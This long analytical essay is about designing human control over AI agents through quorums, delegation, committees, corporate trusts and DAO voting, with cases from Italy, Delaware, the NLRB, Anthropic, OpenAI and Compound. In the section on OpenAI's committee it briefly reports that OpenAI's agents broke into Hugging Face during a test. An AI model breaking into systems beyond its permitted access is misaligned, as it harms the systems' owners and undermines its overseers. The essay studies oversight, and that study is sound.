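| Members who prefer the status quo | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
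|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 of 9 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 of 9 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 of 9 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum made the less popular side more likely to win in every row. The approval quorum helped the status quo a little throughout, and the rejection quorum helped it a lot when opinion was evenly divided. Only the participation quorum significantly increased the number of students who boycotted outright, refusing to vote at any price.

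The participants were students playing for small sums, with no campaign or party telling them what to do. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which nobody had a reason to vote except to win, found that approval quorums caused boycotts too. But a study by Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães of referendums in European Union countries between 1970 and 2007 found, like the later experiment, that abstention was higher under participation quorums but not under approval quorums. The evidence that participation quorums discourage voting seems fairly strong, while whether approval quorums do too depends more on assumptions about voters.

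Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, modeled groups that spend effort getting their supporters to vote. They found that a participation quorum may push turnout below the quorum even when turnout would have exceeded that level without one. They concluded that the quorum should be set at less than half the desired turnout. According to Maniquet and Morelli, participation and approval quorums have substantially the same effect in models of this kind, because leaders rather than individual voters decide who turns out.

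### Italy's referendums

Italians can repeal a law by referendum, but the result is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. On June 8 and 9, 2025, they voted on five questions. Four would have strengthened workers' rights, and the fifth would have made it easier for foreigners to become citizens. *Win for Meloni* (TRT World, 2025) reported that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's coalition urged a boycott and that she visited a polling station without voting. *Italy* (Shelton, 2025) reported that she had encouraged the public not to vote.

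*Referendum without quorum, 30% turnout* (Gagliardi, 2025) reports that turnout inside Italy was 30.6 percent. Including voters abroad, it was 29.9 percent, or 15.2 million of 51.3 million voters. All five questions failed for lack of a quorum, although between 86 and 88 percent of those who chose yes or no supported the four labor questions and 65 percent supported the one on citizenship.

The boycott probably wasn't the only cause of the failure, since turnout fell more than ten million voters short. Nobody can say how many of the people who stayed home were opponents and how many didn't care, because the rule treats them alike. Italy's 1999 referendum on its electoral law is a much clearer case. More than 91 percent of valid votes were in favor, but turnout was 49.6 percent. If about 207,000 more opponents had voted against the change, it would have passed.

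A government that opposes a measure can also make the quorum harder to reach. Before the April 2016 referendum on oil drilling, the campaign group Democracy International complained that the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had called it at short notice, for one day instead of the usual two, and separately from that year's other votes. He and some of his supporters also advised people to abstain. The group was hardly neutral, but the scheduling it complained about required no fraud. An operations manager could make the same choices when scheduling a members' vote on the agent's limit.

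In March 2026, Meloni's own constitutional reform of the judiciary went to a referendum, for which the Italian constitution sets no quorum. Her opponents could win only by voting, and they won with almost 54 percent of the vote on a turnout of almost 59 percent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Italian voters reject judicial reform in a setback for Premier Giorgia Meloni* (2026). The subject and the campaign were different, so the rule can't explain all of the higher turnout, but this time neither side could gain by staying at home.

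### Counting only the votes in favor

In the example with 100 voters, the measure's 45 votes would pass it under an approval quorum of 40 and fall short under one of 50, whether or not the 15 opponents voted, so they would gain nothing by staying at home. Maniquet and Morelli proved that under an approval quorum, voting honestly is always best for people who know what they want. They also found that even for a designer who cares about turnout, an approval quorum works at least as well as a participation quorum set at the same level.

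The right level for an approval quorum is hard to set. In Italy's 2025 referendums, about a quarter of the electorate voted yes on the four labor questions and just under a fifth on the citizenship question. A 20 percent approval quorum would have passed the labor questions and defeated the citizenship question, though opponents who knew about the rule might have voted in greater numbers. If a measure wins easily among those who vote but misses the quorum, its supporters will feel cheated. The Venice Commission gives this as one reason to avoid both turnout and approval quorums, but it accepts approval quorums for fundamental constitutional questions.

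Without a quorum, a small part of the electorate can make a large change. Serbia abolished its quorum before its constitutional referendum of January 2022. The Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework* records that the amendments passed with 60 percent of the vote on a turnout of 30.65 percent, so about 18 percent of the electorate approved them. Under Italy's quorum, a similar turnout made the vote void.

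For a board of nine, an approval quorum of five seems the best of these rules. Delaware allows it, since a company may require more votes than the statutory minimum. Three members could no longer bind all nine, and opponents would gain nothing by staying away. Any five members who agreed could still change the agent's limit. The drawback is that every absence counts as a vote against, so the board would have to meet often or let members vote remotely.

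### When a body loses its quorum

A board can also lose its quorum for months because members resign, die or reach the end of their terms. Delaware bases a quorum on the total number of seats, including vacant ones. In *Mecleary v. John S. Mecleary, Inc* (1923), four directors of a nine-seat board with two vacancies met to fill one of them. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that four were not a quorum, so the election was invalid. Today, the remaining directors can usually fill vacancies even if they are too few for a quorum.

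When George Farley was the only director left on the three-seat board of Applied Energetics, he issued himself 25 million shares and set his salary at $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Applied Energetics v. Farley* that he could not validly do either, because a single director was not a quorum. According to Lexplug's case summary, *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, he had acted alone for about two years, and a court might still validate what he did. Throughout that time, the company's records would have shown his decisions as the board's. An AI agent that took instructions from "the board" would have obeyed him unless something made it check for a quorum.

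Public agencies have staff who keep working when the members can't act. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections and rules on unfair labor practices in the United States, has five seats and a quorum of three. At the end of 2007 it had four members and was about to lose two. It delegated all its powers to a group of three members with a quorum of two. One member's term ended within days, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over 27 months.

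In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board had no authority to decide cases on their own. Two members could act for a group of three if the third was absent or disqualified, but a group with only two members no longer met the statute's requirement of three. The Board, which by then had a quorum again, had to reconsider many of the cases the two had decided.

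The Court did not decide whether delegations to staff survive the loss of a quorum. A federal appeals court had suggested in 2009 that they might not, because under the general law of agency an agent's authority stops when its principal's powers are suspended. But in 2015 the same court let the NLRB's regional directors keep running union elections without a quorum, largely because it deferred to the Board's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has since ended such deference, so the question is less settled than it looked.

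The NLRB lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed a member and left it with two. Apart from short periods when courts reinstated her, the Board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed two new members in December. Regional staff still held elections and investigated complaints, and the general counsel still decided which complaints to prosecute. But an employer who lost before an administrative law judge could appeal to a Board that was unable to rule, and the delay alone often served the employer's purpose. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four of its six members for most decisions, lost its quorum that spring and entered 2026 without one. Its staff continued to publish candidates' financial reports, but the commission could not open new investigations.

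Routine work went on in both agencies, while disputes and new policies waited. Control therefore passed partly to the staff and partly to whoever benefited from delay. The president also gained influence, because someone who can dismiss members or leave seats empty can stop a body from acting without winning any of its votes.

### An agent that keeps working between meetings

An AI agent might place a thousand orders a day for a board that meets four times a year, so a quorum rule can't apply to each order. The members vote on a standing instruction, and any order within its limits is valid. A limit of $4 million a day would let the agent trade about $250 million between meetings, so it matters whether the vote was valid and how long the instruction stays in force.

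A fresh vote with a quorum seems necessary to enlarge the agent's authority, for example by raising its limit, opening a new market to it or letting it change its own settings. It also seems necessary for a single act that the board couldn't undo, such as selling a whole division's holdings. Reducing the agent's authority is less dangerous, so the board could let any two members cut the limit to zero until the next meeting. That power needs an expiry date, because if vacancies left only six members in office, two of them could keep the limit at zero by staying away from every meeting.

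If the board can no longer form a quorum, its old instruction could simply stay in force. The Delaware Code has a similar rule that a company's failure to elect enough directors doesn't affect its otherwise valid acts. But a trading limit would then stay fixed as the market changes, and members who like the limit would have a reason to prevent a quorum. If the instruction lapses at once instead, members who want the agent to stop trading have a reason to prevent a quorum, and so does a competitor who could persuade one or two directors to resign.

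A time limit between these extremes weakens both incentives. Delaware law already puts time limits on authority that people grant in advance. A shareholder's proxy expires after three years unless it provides for longer. A director may sign a consent that takes effect on a later event, but only if that happens within 60 days and the signer is still a director and hasn't withdrawn the consent. The trading board could provide that the limit stays at 4 for 100 days after a missed meeting, then drops to 2, and falls to zero after 200 days. One boycott would change nothing if the members renewed the limit at the next quarterly meeting, about 90 days later, while a long vacancy would gradually stop the agent. For an AI that runs a hospital's supply orders, though, stopping could do more harm than following an outdated instruction, so the final step should be a basic level of service instead of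 zero.

The members also need a way to restore the quorum. When a Delaware company fails to hold its annual meeting, a shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order one, and whoever attends then counts as a quorum, whatever the company's own rules require. A boycott can't block such a meeting, but a small group could end up choosing the directors. This procedure is better used to fill empty seats than to rewrite the agent's instructions.

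The agent itself can check some of this if it receives a record of the nine seats, who attended, how each person voted and when the instruction expires, rather than just a number in a settings file. It could then reject a rise to 8 that only two members had approved, though the operations manager could still falsify the record. The manager would also face a subtler temptation during a long vacancy, because the agent would keep asking questions that the board used to answer, such as whether buying and selling the same shares counts once or twice towards the limit. Each answer might be reasonable, but after a year the manager would have written much of the agent's policy without the board voting on it.

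## Committees and delegates

An operations manager who answers the agent's questions during a long vacancy uses authority the board never gave. The board can avoid this by deciding in advance what to delegate and to whom. Some delegation is unavoidable, because an AI agent needs answers sooner than a board or an electorate can meet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its most capable models for unauthorized behavior and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If its safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A board can approve such a rule, but someone else has to apply it because directors can't meet that quickly.

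### The parts of a delegation

Suppose the trading board creates a committee of three to adjust the agent's daily limit between meetings. The resolution has to settle five things.

| Part | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| Scope | The committee may set any limit from 2 to 5 million dollars |
| Reserved matters | Only the full board may open a new market, replace the agent or change this resolution |
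| Reporting | The committee sends all nine members every change, with reasons, within a day |
| Revocation | Five members can overrule or dissolve the committee |
| Appointment | The board elects the committee for one year |

Restricting a committee's scope limits the damage it can do if its members are badly chosen. If the chair instead picked the members who prefer 7, 8 and 10 million dollars, they would settle on 8 million, although the full board would choose 4 million. With a ceiling of 5 million, they could exceed the board's choice by only 1 million. The floor of 2 million is harder to defend, because it would prevent the committee from stopping the agent in a crisis.

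Reserved matters are the decisions that the full group keeps for itself. Delaware law lets a board give a committee nearly all its powers, except changing the bylaws and approving matters on which shareholders must vote, so the board has to write down any other limits. For an AI agent, reserved matters should probably include changes to the logs and alerts that members use to see what the agent has done, because a committee that could switch these off would control its own reporting.

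Delegation differs from what Tierney calls abdication because the members can revoke it, but that power is of little use if they never learn they have a reason to use it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a strong power of appointment but few other powers. Its trustees, five at full strength, have no financial stake in the company, and their task is to keep it to its mission of benefiting humanity. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

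In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the ordinary shares together carry the rest. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the founders' votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined on general matters.

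The Trust's majority on the board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of seven directors, while the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

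Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders.

If the trustees wanted Anthropic to hold back a model and the founders didn't, the trustees could replace their three directors. The founders' three would presumably oppose them, so the seventh director would decide. If the seventh sided with the founders, the trustees could remove that director only with the nominating committee's consent.

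The Trust can't instruct Claude or Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive and generally no vote on other shareholder matters. To change what Claude does, the trustees would have to elect directors who would order the change or replace the chief executive, and staff would still have to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. By electing directors, the Trust might choose good people over several years, but it couldn't respond to a problem that appeared overnight.

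Stockholders have had ways to change or end the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Fortune (2026), reporting in June on a Harvard Law paper that compares Anthropic with OpenAI, wrote that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact check of the charter from before the listing, gives provisional thresholds since November 2024 of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock and 85 percent of stockholders generally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people the Trust oversees can overrule it. He expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

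A high threshold for abolishing the Trust makes sense, because the Trust could not restrain impatient investors if they could abolish it by simple majority. But the threshold also means that, by design, the shareholders do not meet the test for control. The Trust's stated beneficiary is humanity, which has no vote on the trustees.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, at first with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Later that year it made this an independent board committee that could delay a model's release until the model met safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee sits within the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can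 require safety measures, including halting a release.

The committee can therefore tell OpenAI to hold a model back, but it can't instruct the AI, and its veto doesn't determine how the model behaves or what the company builds next. A veto over releases also comes late. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for changing how it develops models, both concerning models it was still testing. The previous month, its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. There was also preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

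OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that August, and in September it delayed the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee's part in these decisions is unclear. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but does not mention the committee. Under the August rules, staff were responsible for pausing suspicious activity.

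The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private or reviewed them afterwards. Management may also have acted first because it knew the committee could act. But if management always announces the decision, outsiders can't distinguish an influential committee from an idle one. They would see the committee's power only in a dispute, which it might lose. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

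### The committee in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

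The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the teams and auditors and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This gives the committee a right to information and a duty to see that the company fixes problems, but the clause doesn't mention a power to stop training or block a release. The committee can at most instruct the company to fix a problem, and may only be able to ask. Whether it can overrule a chief executive who calls a problem minor will depend on the resolution that each board writes.

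Each board could also dissolve its committee by an ordinary vote, risking only bad publicity. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will develop standards together. The firms therefore largely decide what counts as an "issue".

Anthropic already had a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, which is an advantage. But if the two disagree, neither can outvote the other, and management will probably carry on as before.

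### Handing over a vote

Members can also delegate their own votes without creating a committee. A shareholder, for example, can appoint a proxy to vote at a company meeting, and can either tell the proxy how to vote or leave it to the proxy's judgment.

Liquid democracy goes further by letting each member either vote directly or give their vote to any other member, who may pass it on along with their own. Members can take their votes back at any time, and many systems let them choose different delegates for different subjects. The aim is to let busy people rely on someone they trust without giving up the right to vote themselves.

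When delegates can pass on the votes they hold, a member's vote can help pass a motion that the member opposes. If all nine members vote directly, a motion to raise the trading limit from 4 to 8 fails by five to three, as before. Now suppose the member who prefers 4 is busy and delegates to the member who prefers 6, whose views are fairly close. That member passes both votes to the member who prefers 8, who knows the markets well, and the member who prefers 7 also delegates to the member who prefers 8. The member who prefers 8 now casts four votes, and with the vote of the member who prefers 10, the motion passes by five to four. The member who prefers 4 has supplied the deciding vote but did not choose the delegate who cast it.

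Delegated votes can also pile up with a few people. The best-known test was in Germany's Pirate Party, which used an online platform called LiquidFeedback to develop its policies. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) found "super-voters" who held enough delegated votes that they could have decided many questions, but they often voted with the majority and didn't use all of their power. Their restraint was voluntary, so the result is reassuring only about those people at that time.

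Concentrating votes can make a group less accurate even when members delegate to better judges. In the earlier Condorcet example, nine members who were each right 60 percent of the time formed a majority that was right about 73 percent of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 70 percent of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 70 percent. If they delegate to three such experts, who each hold three votes and make independent errors, the group is right 78 percent of the time. Delegation therefore helps if it makes the average voter more accurate without leaving too few independent voters. Members can't easily judge this, since each sees only their own choice of delegate.

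### AI programs as delegates

An AI program could read every proposal and vote on a member's behalf, so the member wouldn't have to trust a colleague to do it. The idea has attracted most interest in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose voting rules are written partly in blockchain software and usually weight each member's vote by the number of tokens they hold. Turnout in DAOs is often well below 10 percent of eligible members.

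*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested such a voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs that run financial services. For each proposal, the system gathered the text and the results of earlier votes, measured the tone of the forum discussion, tracked how the voting had developed and looked at price movements around the vote. A small language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth and wrote a justification, but cast no real votes.

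The AI's choice matched the actual outcome 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using the agent as a substitute for an average voter, and it shows that an inexpensive model can usually predict the outcome of a DAO vote. The results are less favorable when broken down by type of proposal.

| Proposals | Number | AI matched outcome | Human voters matched outcome |
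|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, calling for a change | 2,553 | 99% | 94% |
| Yes-or-no, not calling for a change | 398 | 64% | 61% |
| Several options, calling for a change | 360 | 89% | 83% |
| Several options, not calling for a change | 71 | 36% | 42% |

The human figures in this table average about 88 percent across all the proposals, so most of the headline 16-point gap comes from how the results were averaged. Three-quarters of the proposals were also of the easiest kind. If proposals for change nearly always pass, a program that always voted yes would also do very well on them.

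Few of the votes were close. On average, the winning option had 94 percent of the voting power. In the 156 cases where it had 60 percent or less, the AI matched the outcome only 54 percent of the time. On contested yes-or-no proposals, it matched 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A delegate is most likely to change the result in votes like these.

The AI still matched 91.7 percent of outcomes when the researchers gave it only what was available at the start, so its accuracy didn't depend entirely on seeing how the voting was going. It may have relied on the history of similar proposals, and it might also have encountered some of the older votes in its training.

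The bigger problem is that matching the outcome is the wrong test for a delegate. Suppose a member is on the winning side of 77 votes in 100 and hands over to an AI that would be on the winning side of 92. The AI must then vote against the member's own choice at least 15 times, even though a member who dissents wants a delegate who does the same. The study's AI also pursued the same goal for everybody, long-term growth, while a member might care more about safety or want to sell next month.

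Past outcomes aren't a neutral standard either, because large token holders often decide them. In the contested votes, the AI sided with 67 percent of the voters on average but only 45 percent of the voting power. That could count in its favor if the members are the principal, or against it if the tokens are. The study also checked how prices moved afterwards, but this doesn't settle whether the AI's choices were good. For most types of proposal, the price rose after about half of the options the AI endorsed, and about as often after those the voters chose.

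A better test would give the AI a statement of what a member wants and some of the member's past votes, then check whether it could predict the rest, especially those where the member was on the losing side. The test would also have to run during real votes, because people who know that an AI is voting can write proposals to appeal to it. If many members use the same model, one weakness could shift all their votes at once.

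Some DAOs are already considering such delegates. Capponi and colleagues cite a 2024 forum proposal for personalized voting agents at Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a blockchain network. A personal agent could follow its owner's wishes much better than the one they tested, if the owner writes those wishes down and keeps them up to date.

*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes three steps towards removing people from the decision. In the last step, AI agents built from profiles of the stakeholders score each proposal against a set of criteria, and the DAO accepts their combined score as its decision without human oversight. The system publishes a report on its reasoning after each vote, but the members themselves do not vote. Whoever writes the profiles and criteria decides what the agents will tend to approve, although the paper describes the result as unbiased. To pass the test for control, the members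 would need the power to reject a decision or switch the system off, through a vote held outside the system.

### How control slips to the delegate

A delegation can follow its rules exactly and still fail badly, because committees depend on the people they oversee for information. If the operations manager prepares the trading committee's reports, the manager decides which of the agent's thousand daily orders to mention. The committee might then approve a higher limit because it never heard about the orders that went wrong.

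The accord partly addresses this by having an outside evaluator, as well as staff, report to the committee. Managers who can dismiss outside accountants can also discourage them from reporting bad news, so for companies listed on American stock exchanges, the law makes the board's audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the accountants. The accord's clause on the committee doesn't give it similar power over the evaluator. A board could add that power, and could also let staff raise concerns with the committee directly.

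The other members may stop paying attention, since they created the committee to save themselves work. If each of the nine reads one report in ten, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them reads any particular report is about 61 percent. If they all skip the same dull reports, the chance is much lower for those. Whoever notices a problem then has to convince four colleagues who haven't read the report. Taking turns, with one member responsible for reading every report each month, would be more efficient.

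An AI can summarize the reports, but it shouldn't be the trading agent or run on instructions that the operations manager writes. Otherwise the members would be relying on the people and systems they want to check.

Even members who notice a problem may not be able to act on it. In liquid democracy, a member can take back a vote alone, but dissolving a committee takes a vote of the group. The trading committee's three members would probably vote to keep it, so under a simple majority rule its opponents would need five of the other six. If committee members couldn't vote on their own removal, four of the six would be enough.

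An expiry date shifts the burden to the committee's supporters. If the committee's authority ends after a year unless five members vote to renew it, four skeptics and one absentee are enough to end it. However, members who have stopped paying attention may renew it out of habit, and the agent keeps following the committee's instructions until its authority expires. Those instructions stay in force even after the committee is dissolved. If its last act was to set the limit at 5, the limit stays at 5, so the resolution that dissolves the committee should also set the new limit.

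## Decentralized autonomous organizations that govern AI

A board needs a manager to carry out its decisions. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) try to do without one by putting some of their rules on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. These rules are stored as smart contracts, programs that run as written whenever someone triggers them. If the contract that counts the votes also holds the money, it can make a payment that members approve without a manager having to send it. Using votes to control an AI's behavior is much harder, and Botto, an AI artist that a DAO has governed since 2021, still depends on a few people for that.

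### A decision step by step

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a governance procedure that many DAOs have copied. It has ten million tokens, called COMP. In 2024, a proposal went through six steps.

1. **Threshold.** Someone who controls at least 25,000 COMP submits a proposal. It contains the exact operations the contract will perform, such as sending a number of tokens to an address, and a description in ordinary language.
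2. **Snapshot.** About two days later, the contract fixes each member's votes according to the tokens they control at that moment.
3. **Vote.** Members have about three days to vote, with one vote per token.
4. **Quorum.** The proposal passes if it has more votes for than against and at least 400,000 in favor. This is an approval quorum of 4 percent of all tokens.
5. **Waiting period.** Nothing happens for two days, so members can check what they have approved.
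6. **Execution.** Anyone may then trigger the contract, which performs the operations.

If the trading board worked like this, with one token per member and a contract that held its funds, five votes would change the limit from 3 to 4 without the operations manager's help.

Other DAOs set the steps differently. On the Cosmos network, a proposal needs a deposit of 250 ATOM (the network's token) within 14 days, and any number of people may contribute to it. At least 40 percent of the voting power must then vote.

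The snapshot of token holdings stops people from borrowing votes for a few seconds. Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, had no such protection in April 2022. An attacker borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal to hand over the reserves and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The project lost about $182 million.

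Members can also approve a proposal whose code differs from its description. In May 2023, someone submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, and described it as similar to one that had already passed. After members approved it, hidden code let the proposer replace the contract and take 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate votes combined. Few members can read code, so whoever writes the description has much the same power as a chair who words the motion.

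### Votes that a few people carry out

Voters must pay a fee to vote on a blockchain, so many DAOs vote on a free platform called Snapshot. The DAO that runs the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a directory of blockchain addresses, uses both methods and describes Snapshot voting as a way for members to signal their views. A Snapshot vote is recorded publicly but does not transfer any money. Usually a few people who hold the keys to the treasury must then act on the result, and they can delay, misread or ignore it.

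The labels on governance websites can hide this difference. The Unlock Protocol DAO approved its budget for the first half of 2026 by 4.54 million votes to none, and the voting site marked the proposal "Executed". But the proposal contained no operations for a contract to perform, so somebody still had to make the payments.

Even a vote that controls a contract can fail to produce a payment. In January 2026, an ENS proposal needed about 959,000 USDC (a digital dollar), and the contract held enough when the vote took place. According to ENS, an automatic payment arrangement then took out about 616,000, leaving about 505,000 when the proposal was ready to run. The approved payment could not go through, even though every rule had worked as written.

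### Compound's Proposal 289

In July 2024, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. They wanted to invest it for a year in goldCOMP, their own product, which was supposed to earn a return. Earlier requests that year had failed, but this one, Proposal 289, passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636, or 51.8 percent.

Opponents called it an attack on the treasury. The group answered that it had followed the rules and that COMP ought to earn its holders some income. The winning side had 6.8 percent of all COMP, and turnout was only 13.2 percent. With turnout that low, a group can win by gathering tokens and delegated votes before the snapshot. The group's votes were worth about $33 million at the time, but people who buy tokens to vote don't necessarily lose that money, since they can sell the tokens afterwards.

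About 49,000 more votes against, half a percent of the supply, would have defeated the proposal. The snapshot that keeps out borrowed votes also prevented members who noticed the danger during the vote from adding votes by buying or delegating tokens.

Two days later, Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal. In exchange, a Compound contributor proposed paying 30 percent of the protocol's reserves each year to members who locked up their COMP. The waiting period before execution had given the two sides time to settle the matter privately.

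Compound did better on the test for control than it might seem, because a majority of the votes cast beat the people who normally ran the organization. But those votes came from only a fifteenth of the tokens. If Compound had governed an AI, the same group could have voted to put its own people in charge of the servers.

### Emergency councils

Some DAOs let a small group step in when there is no time for a vote or when a vote has gone badly wrong. In 2024, ENS members created a security council of eight people, any four of whom could cancel a proposal before it took effect. The power was to expire after two years. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, elects a council of twelve, and nine of them can change its software immediately in an emergency.

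A council that can only cancel proposals keeps the default in place, like the two members who could cut the trading limit to zero until the next meeting, whereas one that can rewrite the software is an administrator. An AI that acts every minute seems to need a council that can pause it. The council should have to publish its reasons, and the organization's members should be able to overrule it by a larger majority. Without such a rule, the council could cancel Proposal 289 and any other proposal it disliked.

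### How concentrated the votes are

Proposal 289 was unusually close. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than ten participants held a majority of the voting power in 17 of 21 DAOs. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias and colleagues, 2023) calculated that, on average, fewer than three voters were enough to supply half the votes cast on a Compound proposal.

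Insiders hold a good deal of the voting power in DAOs. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) studied contributors, the people who work on a DAO or have a formal role in it. In at least 7.5 percent of DAOs, contributors on average held enough votes to decide proposals alone, and in about 20 percent they had decided at least one proposal alone. Tokens also changed hands shortly before about 15 percent of the votes studied.

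Voters with a lot of power do not always use it to override others. In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) studied Compound, Uniswap and ENS and found that the largest voters rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted. Similarly, the super-voters of Germany's Pirate Party usually sided with the majority.

The counts may make control look more dispersed or more concentrated than it is. One person can use many addresses, and a single address may belong to a delegate who answers to hundreds of members or to another DAO that votes by its own rules. All of these figures predate Proposal 289, and the distribution may have changed since.

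### What Botto's members vote on each week

Botto makes and sells images. The German artist Mario Klingemann conceived it, and *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) describes it formally. A program combines random words and sentences into prompts, text-to-image models turn the prompts into pictures, and a "taste model" selects 350 a week for the members to judge. In 2022 it chose from about 4,000 images. Botto's documentation now gives a figure of up to 70,000, and at that maximum members see about one in 200.

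Botto's voting page shows members two images at a time, and they pick one. Members back their favorites with points. According to Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, members get one point a week for each token they have staked, or locked up with the DAO, and anyone who logs in gets 100 points without owning a token. A member who stakes 10,000 tokens therefore gets about as many points as 100 people who only log in. New images join a pool of 1,050. At the end of the week, the leading image goes to auction and the 349 with the fewest points drop out.

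Votes also train the prompt generator and the taste model, but in training, 500 votes for an image from separate people count for more than 2,000 votes from one person. A large holder can therefore more easily decide which image Botto sells than what its models learn.

Voters who stake tokens share in the auction proceeds, so it's not obvious what the models learn from a vote. In Fortune's *An ‘inverse cyborg’ named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025), Klingemann himself asked whether people vote for what they like or for what they think will sell, and a model trained on the votes can't distinguish these motives.

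The taste model imitates past votes, so it could trap members in their old preferences. To prevent this, the system includes some prompts and images unlike those it has shown before. Members still can't vote for a picture the taste model has left out.

Since July 2025, some images have come from a slower process, described in Botto's *Creative Reasoning*. Language models choose an idea, make an image, criticize it and try again, typically up to ten times. They score the results on measures such as composition and "populist appeal", and compare them with earlier images and their votes. This process supplied a sixth of the voting pool at first. Members' votes and written comments help adjust its methods, but someone had to choose the measures used for scoring.

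Every thirteenth week, Botto's members don't vote, and the taste model picks the image that best fits the previous twelve. Yu and Wohl (2026), in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*, call control over Botto "distributed but asymmetrical" because the models determine what members see. They point out that outsiders can check the DAO's formal votes but not the weekly votes on images, which happen inside Botto's own app.

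Turnout in BottoDAO is low. Chung and Holland (2026), in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human*, reported more than $6 million in sales and 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active. Simon Hudson, who co-leads the DAO, told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that between 100 and 200 people vote in a typical week, which is less than 1 percent of the membership.

### Formal proposals, and who carries them out

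Members can also put questions to a formal vote, such as which image models Botto uses, where it exhibits, how it splits its income and how much its staff may spend. Botto's *Governance Process* sets a timetable of 12 to 20 days. The organizers' moderators review a draft for two or three days, members debate it for seven, and a 72-hour vote on Snapshot follows within the next week. The team launches each vote, and only one can run at a time, so a slow moderator could delay a proposal without rejecting it.

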